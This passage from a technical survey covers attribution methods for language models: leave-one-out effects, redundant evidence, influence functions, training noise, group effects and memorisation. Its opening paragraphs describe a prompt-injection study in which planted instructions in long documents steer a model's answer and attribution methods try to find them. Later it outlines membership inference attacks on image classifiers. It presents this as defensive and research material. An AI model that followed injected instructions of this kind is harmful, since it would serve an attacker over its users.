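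This matters when someone is investigating an attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that contains both a genuine sentence giving a television show's release date and a planted instruction to output the same date. Deleting either one alone barely changes the answer, so the planted text looks harmless.

They tested this by inserting a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents and asking each method to pick the five most responsible 100-word passages. With leave-one-out, only 17% to 21% of the chosen passages contained any of the instruction, depending on the dataset. The figure rose to between 94% and 98% when they gave the model each passage on its own and measured how likely it was to produce the attacker's answer. Testing passages individually works well on this attack because each copy of the instruction is effective alone. When Wang,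 Zou and colleagues split an attack into two texts that worked only in combination, testing passages individually identified only 14% of the malicious passages.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much repetition ordinary documents contain. They took 157 facts needed to answer questions about long reports, slides and papers. Of these, 59 appeared in more than one place, and the other 98 served as controls. Each model received six pages, which always included a repeat of the fact if there was one. The researchers covered the region the benchmark lists as evidence, then every region they had found that states the fact. The table shows how many initially correct answers stayed correct.

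| Model | Listed region covered | Every known copy covered | Controls, listed region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers about repeated facts, covering the listed region did not change the answer, but covering every copy of the fact did. A leave-one-out test would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage from the masking itself doesn't explain the result.

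The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers about repeated facts per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose the facts rather than sampling them at random. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also answered more controls correctly after masking than the study's standard allowed. In most of those cases the fact was still visible in the pages, which would make the reported effect too small. In a separate sample, 19.5% of questions involved a fact with a copy outside the listed region, and human reviewers' corrections suggest the true figure is closer to a third. Such copies were most common in financial reports.

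Covering every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. As with the trainee assassin and the supervisor, removals give the same results whichever copy the model used. The test also requires finding the copies first. An automatic search by Yuan and colleagues recovered 78% of the difference between covering one region and covering all the known ones.

The model's memory can also duplicate information in the input. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. This happened for 1% to 16% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. They then tested whether leave-one-out effects on the original passages could predict which claims they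 had attributed to memory. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing a passage can have little effect whether the answer came from the passages or from memory, because the other passages or the model's memory can still supply it.

Some scoring methods deliberately give little or no credit to repeated information. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose a score called RISE that credits each part of a prompt only for information that the rest doesn't contain. They introduce it with an example in which two people give the same directions to a café, and argue that the first should get most of the credit. But they also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. That is reasonable when choosing a single passage to cut from a prompt, but cutting every passage that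 scores zero would remove the duplicated information entirely.

### Leave-one-out as a standard for other methods

Researchers also treat leave-one-out effects as the correct answers when they evaluate faster methods. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), for example, gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of each part of a prompt to within a chosen error. The number of model runs it needs depends on that error but not on the number of parts.

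*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs to each layer until it reaches the words of the text. It doesn't need a separate run of the model for every word.

Their main argument for leave-one-out is that it depends only on what a model computes, not on how. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, a common LRP rule gives the three inputs credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases, so the leave-one-out effects agree. But they don't divide up the credit, because multiplication behaves like an AND system and the effects add up to 72, three times the output.

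You et al. then compared two versions of LRP on BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. AttnLRP passes some of the score back through the attention weights, whereas CP-LRP treats those weights as fixed. On single sentences, CP-LRP's scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the average correlation was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. The researchers suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features.

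These correlations measure how well each version approximates leave-one-out, and CP-LRP is clearly better at this on short texts. But they can't show which version explains the model better when words are redundant. If "superb" and "excellent" are each enough for a positive prediction, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, so a method that gave both words high scores would have a lower correlation with it.

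Another test in the same paper suggests that this concern is real. You et al. removed words cumulatively, once from the highest-scoring down and once from the lowest-scoring up, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means a method better separates important words from unimportant ones.

| Method | Gap, single sentences | Gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
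| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Leave-one-out did worse than both of the methods it was supposed to evaluate, and on full reviews its gap was about half as large as theirs. On single sentences, the version of LRP that agreed less with leave-one-out had the larger gap. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since removing words one after another eventually removes every copy of a piece of evidence. But a text with many words missing is also unlike BERT's training data, which could affect the methods differently, so the pattern doesn't prove that redundancy is the cause.

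Using leave-one-out as the standard can also remove difficult cases from a benchmark. DocAttriBench tests whether models can point to their evidence. Its correct regions were chosen by masking parts of a page one at a time, and ambiguous questions were discarded. Yuan and colleagues checked 145 of the original questions and found that the benchmark had kept 68% of those without a copy of the evidence elsewhere, but only 37% of those with one. A method can therefore score well on the benchmark after facing few of the questions where removing one region is least reliable.

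## What does removing a single training example show?

Training data is also redundant. The same fact may appear on thousands of web pages, so a model can still learn it from the others if one is removed. Unlike removing part of a prompt, removing a training example means retraining the model, and a retrained model would differ from the original even if nothing had been deleted.

### Two distributions of models

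The starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. The dataset determines the distribution, and removing an example changes it.

On this view, v(S) has to be the mean behaviour of all the models that training on S might produce. The leave-one-out effect is still v(D) − v(D∖{i}), but it is now the difference between the means of two distributions.

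Comparing average predictions across training runs can miss an effect of removing an example. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. They also ranked random subsets of two datasets by how much removing them changed the mean, and again by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members for one dataset and 11% for the other, about what chance would produce.

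*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler illustration. Suppose that removing example A always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing example B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Someone who can retrain only once should remove A, since removing B will probably achieve nothing, but someone who plans to train 50 models and keep the best should remove B.

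Panda and colleagues instead measure how easily an observer could tell from the results of training whether the example was in the data. If the results with and without it follow two bell curves of equal width, this depends only on the gap between the means divided by that width. An example therefore counts as influential only if its effect is large compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

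### Testing an example on itself

The memorisation score, which the machine-learning researcher Vitaly Feldman introduced, is the leave-one-out effect of an example on the model's answer to that same example. It can be close to 1 for the photograph of a cat labelled "chair". For an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "cat", it is close to 0, because the model learns the same thing from the other cat photographs. *APEX* (2026) notes that, across datasets, examples with high scores tend to be atypical or hard.

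*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both score high, so a high score doesn't mean that learning the example was a mistake. A photograph of an unusual breed of cat, for instance, may be the only one that helps the model recognise that breed later. An investigator can distinguish the two by measuring what Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence, the effect of one example on the model's answer to another. The photograph of the rare breed will have a large effect on the model's answer to at least one test photograph, while a mislabelled photograph probably won't.

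Computing every score by leaving out one example at a time would take too many training runs. As Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced the number of runs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training many models on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it, so every model contributed to every example's score. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) applied this approach with 100 models to images of the digit 9, which was rare in the training data. Each of the ten highest-scoring examples appeared exactly once in the full training set.

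### Why copies score low

Suppose m training examples contain the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it, like the parts of the OR system. If m = 1, the model doesn't learn the fact without that example, so the example's effect is 1. If m is 2 or more, removing any one example has an effect of zero, even though the model wouldn't learn the fact if all of them were removed.

Using random subsets reduces the problem, because the other copies may be missing too. If each example is in a subset with probability p, a copy makes a difference only when all m − 1 others are absent, so its average effect is (1 − p)^(m−1).

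| Copies of the fact | Full data, one copy removed | Random 70% subsets | Random 50% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

So a score computed from subsets isn't quite the leave-one-out effect on the full dataset, and for duplicated examples the difference can be large.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how duplication affects a language model. They took 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and added 100 further questions, each with five versions of its answer, the original and four copies that each had one token replaced at random. They trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, each on a random half of these records, and measured how much including a record lowered the loss (prediction error) on that record.

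| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest effect on the record, divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The near-duplicated records appear about a third as memorised as the unique ones when measured by self-influence. Yet when Meeus and colleagues gave the models only the questions, the models' answers were about five times as close to the originals for the near-duplicated records as for the unique ones. This is unsurprising, since a model saw on average two and a half versions of each duplicated answer and only half of the unique records. Someone who used self-influence to decide which records might leak private information would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

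The self-influence of the near-duplicates fell less than the table of copies predicts. With five perfect substitutes and 50% subsets, it would have been about 6% of the value for a unique record, but it was 35%. An answer with a changed token is an imperfect substitute, and the loss still improves when a model sees a familiar answer again.

The last row of the results suggests a way to detect the problem. If an example's effect on itself (its self-influence) is barely larger than another example's effect on it, the two probably carry the same information. Meeus and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Among images with above-median self-influence, they looked for the one with the smallest ratio of self-influence to another image's influence on it. Its self-influence was 0.6680, and the influence of the other image, a near-duplicate, was 0.6681.

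A duplicate makes the effect of removal larger when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test set. Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image had an effect above 0.4 on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. A training example therefore has a large effect when it resembles the test example and few other training examples do.

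### How many runs does it take?

Let s be the standard deviation of the measured behaviour between runs on the same data. If an investigator trains n models with the example and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To detect an effect of 0.1s at two standard errors, we need

0.1s = 2s√(2/n), so n = 800.

That is 1,600 training runs to test one example, and an effect of exactly that size would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,600 runs with the example and another 1,600 without it.

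We may need fewer runs if the two runs in each pair share their starting parameters and data order, because some of the random variation then cancels when we subtract. With a correlation of ρ between paired results, the number of pairs needed falls to 800(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 brings it down to 80. This reduction disappears if a small change early in training makes the two runs diverge.

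Noise also makes good predictions of leave-one-out effects look bad. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relevant formula. Suppose we predict the effects of several removals, then check the predictions against averages over R runs per removal. The correlation we observe is

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance between runs divided by the variance of the true effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1s, then λ is 100. A perfect set of predictions would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the results of single runs, 0.71 with averages of 100 runs, and 0.89 with averages of 400.

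The linear datamodelling score, a standard test of attribution methods, uses removals of random subsets. Vary and colleagues estimated λ for such removals at 3.43 for an image classifier and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. A perfect method checked against single runs of the image classifier would therefore score 0.48. Removing one example usually changes much less than removing a subset, so its λ should be far higher.

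They also show how to correct for the noise. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the variance between runs, which they then subtract from the variance of the observed results. This recovers the correlation a noiseless experiment would have found, but an auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular example still needs the extra runs.

### Is the signal there?

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining, but several earlier studies found that these estimates barely correlate with the effects measured by retraining. Some researchers took this as evidence that the estimates don't work for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy".

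They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs. They removed single examples, retrained, and compared the results with predictions from unrolled differentiation, which traces how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every step of training. With one run per removal, the correlation was close to zero. When they compared averages over hundreds of runs, it approached 90%. They hadn't paired the runs, so the higher correlation came from averaging alone.

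Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a similar test on a language model. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia articles and chose 50 at random to be removed one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, for 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order. When they removed a passage, they left its batch one example short so that the later batches stayed the same.

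For each of 487 test passages, they compared the measured effects of the 50 removals with estimates from two fast versions of influence functions. The average rank correlation was 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) for their own method, LoRIF, and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for an older one, LoGRA. The intervals account for the choice of test passages but not for the choice of the 50 removals or the seeds.

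So single-example effects in a language model are at least partly predictable. Errors in the estimates, noise left over after 50 seeds, or both could explain why the correlation is only moderate. If λ were 100, even perfect estimates would reach a correlation of only 0.58.

Both experiments support the claim that the signal exists but takes many training runs to detect. They also show the claim's practical limits. A passage in the GPT-2 experiment made up about a thousandth of the training data, while a document used to train a large language model may be one of billions. Nobody can afford to train such a model hundreds of times. If removing a document changes a model less than reshuffling the data does, the result does little to explain why the one model a developer actually trained behaves as it does.

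### More runs don't help with redundancy

If two copies of an example are each enough to teach a fact, removing one has no effect, so v(D) and v(D∖{i}) are equal. Averaging over more runs cancels the errors in individual runs, but it doesn't change this result because the true difference is zero. To learn that the copies matter, the investigator has to remove both.

Removing one copy of a duplicated example can still have some effect, because training is random and a copy may not teach the fact in every run. Suppose each copy independently has a 50% chance of teaching it. A model trained on five copies then knows the fact with probability 31/32, and a model trained on four knows it with probability 15/16. Removing any one copy therefore lowers the probability by 1/32, or about 0.03. These five effects add up to about 0.16, but removing all five copies lowers the probability by about 0.97.

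In this case redundancy makes the noise problem worse. At two standard errors, detecting the effect of a fact's only copy, which is 0.5, takes about four runs with the copy and four without it, while detecting the effect of one copy out of five takes 364 of each. An investigator who stops after 50 runs would probably find no effect and could easily conclude that the fact came from somewhere else.

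### When the example appears in training

Averaging over random orders also hides how much an example's effect depends on its position. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example's target. Example A's target is 1 and example B's is −1.

| Order | Final value | Final value without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
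| B, then A | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

A has three times the effect when it comes last, because no later training on B undoes it. The average effect over both orders is 0.5, which differs from the effect in either order.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies the effect within one particular training run. It defines the effect as the change in the final model's loss if an example is missing from the step that used it, with the same starting parameters and all the other data in the same order. A developer investigating an existing model needs this version. The average over orders is more useful for deciding which data to include in the next model.

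Computing the effect exactly would mean restarting training from the step in question, so they derive an approximation. It starts with the change that the example made to the parameters at that step, then subtracts a correction for each later example. The correction is larger when the two examples change the parameters in similar directions. For example, an early text on quantum computing loses much of its influence if many more texts on the subject follow, because the later texts are partly redundant with it and would make up for its loss.

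They applied the method to Pythia-410M, a small language model, training it on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Influence was very high briefly at the start, when the model was changing fastest, then dropped and stayed low for a long stretch before gradually rising towards the end. The estimates treat training as plain gradient descent, which is simpler than the optimizers developers normally use for language models. But an experiment with actual training supports the pattern. Choosing better data only during the early and late periods improved the model almost as much as choosing it throughout.

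Even an example's effect on itself depends on timing. Wang, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes through a set of Wikipedia articles and looked for the training texts that most influenced a passage about a military video game, which was itself in the training data. After the second and third passes, the most influential text was the passage itself. After the first pass, it was a text about the history of war, because the passage had appeared during the stretch of low influence.

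Some attribution scores are sensitive to the order of the training data for a different reason. Panda and colleagues trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The image that originally came first had a high influence score before the swap and a much lower one after it. When they reshuffled the data over many runs, three widely used methods (influence functions, TracIn and TRAK) often gave different results from run to run about which examples mattered most.

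The leave-one-out effects may still have been stable. TracIn adds up how much the training steps on an example improve the model's answer to a test question. Suppose two identical examples each halve the model's error, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. TracIn gives 0.5 to whichever comes first and 0.25 to the other, so swapping them swaps their scores. But removing just one of them would leave a final error of 0.5 instead of 0.25, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0.25 in either order. TracIn is closer to measuring production, in Hall's sense, than dependence. Scoring individual training steps can't explain the instability of influence functions, which use only the final model.

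The method Panda and colleagues propose gave much more consistent rankings, but consistency alone isn't evidence of accuracy, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary list would be perfectly consistent.

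## Can single-example effects be added up to a group's effect?

Many questions about training data concern groups of examples. A company may want to know how one supplier's documents affected its model, or which few thousand examples it should add next. Retraining the model separately without each candidate group is impractical, so the usual shortcut is to estimate each example's effect once, with an influence function, and add up the estimates.

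### Where the sum comes from

Let θ be a model's parameters and f(θ) the behaviour we want to explain, such as the loss on a test question. Training on N examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss. We can derive the influence function in three steps, following *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026).

We begin by changing the weight of every example in a group S by a small amount ε. Training then minimizes

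(average loss over all N examples) + ε × (total loss over S).

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/N the group's losses cancel out, which is the same as leaving the group out.

Next we work out how the parameters shift. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂. The new weight adds ε Σ gᵢ to the overall gradient, and the parameters have to move by some amount δ that cancels this addition. A small move changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. So Hδ = −ε Σ gᵢ, and setting ε to −1/N gives

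δ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, summed over the examples in S.

Finally, we multiply this shift by the gradient of f:

change in f ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹gᵢ, summed over the examples in S.

If f is a loss, a positive result means that removing the group makes the model worse.

Each example contributes one term, which is the same whatever else is in the group. The estimates therefore add up exactly, but only because we replaced two curves with straight lines, one for how the parameters respond to the weights and one for how f responds to the parameters. The effects of retraining don't generally add up this way, as Heo and colleagues point out. An auditor therefore can't learn anything about the model from the fact that influence scores add up, because this follows from the formula.

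For neural networks, H is too large to invert directly, so researchers also have to approximate it. Because the formula describes a single minimum, it leaves out the noise between training runs.

### Too small for removal, too large for addition

Heo and colleagues write that summing individual effects overestimates the combined effect of near-duplicates but underestimates the effect of groups of similar examples. Both statements are correct, because the first is about adding data and the second is about removing it.

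We can see why from a model whose only parameter, θ, is also its prediction. Its training examples are identical, each with a target value of 1. Training minimizes the sum of ½(1 − θ)² over the examples, plus a penalty of ½θ² that pulls the prediction towards zero. With m examples, the trained model predicts m/(m + 1).

| Copies in the training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
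| Prediction | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |

Removing one of five copies lowers the prediction by 0.033. Five such effects add up to 0.167, but removing all five copies lowers the prediction by 0.833. Adding one copy to an empty dataset raises the prediction by 0.5. Five such gains add up to 2.5, but adding all five copies raises the prediction by only 0.833.

A group's joint effect is the same size whether the group is added or removed, but the sum of its single-example effects depends on the direction. If the examples are redundant, each contributes less when the others are present, so the effects of removing them one at a time add up to less than the joint effect, and the gains from adding each one alone add up to more. If the examples are complementary, the removal effects add up to too much and the separate gains to too little.

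The influence function does slightly worse than exact leave-one-out here. It estimates a loss of 0.028 per copy, or 0.139 for all five.

### Predictions against retraining

In the five-copy example, the sum misses most of the effect. It was much more accurate in an early test on real data, reported in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019). They trained logistic regression models (simple linear classifiers) on five datasets, for tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of 0.25% to 25% of the examples and retrained without each group. They chose mostly coherent groups, such as examples with similar features, to try to make the sum fail.

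The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. But the predicted effects were often far off in size, and usually too small. The ranking was also reasonably accurate for groups that arise naturally. When Koh and colleagues grouped sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre.

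To explain the errors in size, they compared the influence function with a Newton step. Both start from the same gradients. The influence function divides them by the curvature of the full training loss, which includes the removed examples, while the Newton step uses only the curvature of the remaining examples. In most of their experiments, the Newton step predicted the results of retraining very closely.

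The Newton step is exact for squared error, which the five-copy example uses. The total curvature in that example is 6, with 5 from the copies and 1 from the penalty. The influence function divides by the full 6 and gives 0.139, while the Newton step divides by only the penalty's 1 and gives 0.833.

Koh and colleagues prove a general version for k copies of one example in a linear classifier. If f is the model's prediction on a test point, then

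Newton estimate = influence estimate / (1 − kh),

where h is the share of the curvature that one copy supplies in its own direction. In our example h is 1/6 and k is 5, so the Newton estimate is six times as large. The correction factor is never below 1, which is why the influence function underestimates the effect. It still ranks groups correctly if their factors are similar.

The factor isn't guaranteed to be similar across groups. It can be as large as 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the greatest curvature of the training loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. A strong penalty therefore makes the influence function accurate. Koh and colleagues used weak penalties, so their theory allowed far worse rankings than they observed. They also constructed artificial data on which the two estimates had opposite signs, and groups of copied examples whose factors differed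 so much that the ranking was no longer reliable.

The factor is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. The sum is therefore least reliable for a group that contains every copy of something rare, which is the group an investigator would want to remove to find out where a model learned an obscure fact.

### Rescaling each example

A Newton step needs a new matrix inverse for every group, which is too slow for searching through many groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose taking a Newton step for each example separately and adding up the results. In logistic regression this only requires multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where

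hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the example's list of features, ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability for it, and H is the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average loss.

The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. Without a penalty, the hᵢ of all the examples add up to the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average hᵢ is 0.01, and rescaling changes a typical estimate by about 1%. With 200 examples, the average is 0.5, and rescaling doubles a typical estimate.

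Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from five classification tasks involving images, sounds and emails. Rescaled estimates were usually close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects. This may explain why Koh and colleagues found such good rankings. If most examples have similar factors above 1, ordinary influence underestimates every group by a similar proportion, which largely preserves their order. When the factors vary, the ranking can be wrong. On a task of distinguishing cats from dogs, ordinary influence put groups in the wrong order and rescaled influence did not.

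In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), the same two researchers worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression on normally distributed features. They assume that the number of parameters d and the number of removed examples k are both much smaller than the square root of the dataset's size. For random groups, when d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is roughly √(d/k) times the Newton step's. With 1,000 parameters and 10 removed examples, the influence function's error would be about ten times as large as the Newton step's, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

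Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, though, because the result is still a sum. In the five-copy example, it gives each copy its exact leave-one-out effect of 0.033, so the total is 0.167 instead of 0.833. The proof that rescaled estimates stay close to Newton steps assumes that different examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, but duplicates pull them in the same direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method only on logistic regression.

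### Adding a term for each pair

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order estimate of how the parameters shift but allow f to curve. Write uᵢ for H⁻¹gᵢ, let u be the sum of the uᵢ over the group, and let H_f be the Hessian of f. Their estimate of the change in f after removing the group is

(1/N) ∇f(θ̂) · u + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u.

The first term is the ordinary influence sum. Expanding the second term gives κ(a, b)/N² for every pair of examples a and b, where κ(a, b) = u_aᵀH_f u_b, plus a smaller correction for each example alone. If f is a loss, a positive κ means the pair is redundant, since removing both does more damage than their separate effects predict. A negative κ means they are complementary.

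For logistic regression with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, they show that

κ(a, b) = (ŷ_a − y_a)(ŷ_b − y_b) × (similarity of a and b),

where y is the true label, ŷ is the predicted probability of class 1, and the similarity depends on both Hessians. Suppose class 1 is "cat", and the model gives two similar cat photographs a probability of 0.8. Both errors are −0.2, their product is 0.04, and the photographs are redundant. Now pair one of them with a similar-looking photograph of a dog to which the model gives a cat probability of 0.3. The errors are −0.2 and 0.3, the product is −0.06, and the two are complementary. This makes sense, because a cat and a dog that look alike show the model where to draw the boundary, while a second similar cat mostly repeats the first.

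The extra term may also explain why Koh and colleagues' sums tended to understate effects on test loss only when removing the group made the model worse. A loss usually curves upwards, so this term is usually positive. It increases the predicted damage from removing helpful examples but reduces the predicted benefit of removing harmful ones.

To test the estimate, Heo and colleagues built groups designed to be difficult. Each group contained 400 examples (100 for the smallest dataset), made up of a random training example and its nearest neighbours according to the model's outputs. They retrained without each of 50 groups on six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. The ordinary sum's rank correlation with the actual effects was high for some combinations and near zero for others. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest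 correlation in all six, with an improvement of up to 0.67.

Those are large gains in ranking, but the estimated size of the effect can still be far off. In the five-copy example, let f be the squared-error loss on the fact, ½(1 − θ)². Removing all five copies raises this loss by 0.486. The ordinary sum predicts an increase of 0.023, and the pairwise term raises that prediction only to 0.033, because the formula still starts from a parameter shift that is six times too small. If f is the prediction itself, H_f is zero and the pairwise term makes no difference. An earlier method by Basu, You and Feizi corrects the parameter shift instead, but its results were unstable when Heo and colleagues tried it on the same tasks.

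A sum can also hide disagreement within a group. If the total is near zero, the members may have no effect, or half of them may help while the other half do harm. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) split each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and gave each cluster's contribution its own weight. Fitting one weight to the whole group already predicted the size of a group's effect better than the plain sum. Using two weights instead of one raised the median R², which measures how well predicted sizes match actual ones, from 0.891 to 0.945 for random groups containing 30% of a dataset of dog and fish photographs, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for random 1% groups in an image network.

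Even the plain sum ranked these groups accurately, probably in part because random groups contain fewer closely related examples than the groups Heo and colleagues built. The comparison was also easier because Choi and colleagues adjusted the original model instead of retraining from scratch. They reduced the group's weight while penalizing changes to the model's parameters and to its outputs on the training data, so their figures don't show how well the method predicts full retraining.

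### Why the best examples make a poor set

Developers often use influence scores to choose training data by ranking the candidates and taking the highest. Researchers use the same shortcut to find the group whose removal would change a model most. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) criticizes it for ignoring interactions among the chosen examples. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so many of those at the top may teach the model the same thing.

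Heo and colleagues picked a small training set of handwritten digit images by each image's ordinary influence. Most of the images came from a few digits, which left few or no examples of the others to learn from, and a network trained on this set did worse than one trained on a random selection.

They then used the pairwise term to choose examples one at a time. Adding data shifts the parameters in the opposite direction from removing it, which flips the sign of the first term but not the second. The score is therefore higher for examples that reduce the loss and lower for examples that overlap with those already chosen.

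Their largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, the researchers used each method to select 13,534 (5%) of about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. They then trained the model on each selection and tested it on the matching task.

| Selection method | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
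| Ordinary influence | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| LESS (similarity of gradients to the task's) | 41.8 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (similarity of text representations) | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed (similarity of text representations) | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.7 | 66.9 |

The pairwise method scored highest on five of the seven tasks and was the only one to beat random selection on all of them. Comparing it with ordinary influence isolates the effect of the pairwise term, because the two methods are otherwise the same and took the same amount of computing, about 31 GPU-hours. Ordinary influence did worse than random selection on most tasks, even though it scores each example by its estimated benefit to the task.

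The result shows that ignoring overlap between examples can hurt performance. It is weaker evidence that the estimated interactions are accurate, since any reasonable penalty on similar examples might have helped. The two text-similarity methods did better on the maths problems, perhaps because those problems are so alike that near-copies of them are useful training data.

### Removing data changes what remains

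In the five-copy example, each copy has an effect of 0.033 while the other four are present. Deleting those four raises the remaining copy's effect to 0.5. The copy and the training method are unchanged, but the copy is now the only source of the fact.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, found a similar change in image classifiers. They used a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The attacker trains many other models on random halves of the data, compares those trained with the example to those trained without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. The attack works well when training on an example changes the model's answer to it, so an example's exposure to the attack is closely related to its memorisation score.

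Researchers trained 200,000 models to measure how exposed each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images was to an attack that guesses whether an image was in a model's training data. When set to wrongly flag only 0.01% of the images that weren't in the training data, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of those that were. Most of its successes came from a small number of unusual images. Among the 45,000 least exposed images, it identified only 0.1%.

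When Carlini and colleagues deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models, the attack's success fell from 1.5% to 0.6% of the remaining images, not to the 0.1% a developer might have expected. Some images that had been safe were now exposed. The researchers compared this to an onion, where removing one layer reveals another.

They tested four other explanations and rejected them all.

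| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exposure scores were noisy | Measure them twice, with 100,000 models each time | The scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same |
| The dataset was smaller | Delete 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed | The attack succeeded about as often as on the full dataset |
| The deletion freed capacity to memorize other images | Fill the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another dataset | The remaining images stayed about as exposed as without the new ones |
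| The dataset contained duplicates | Delete 5,275 duplicates first | The effect remained |

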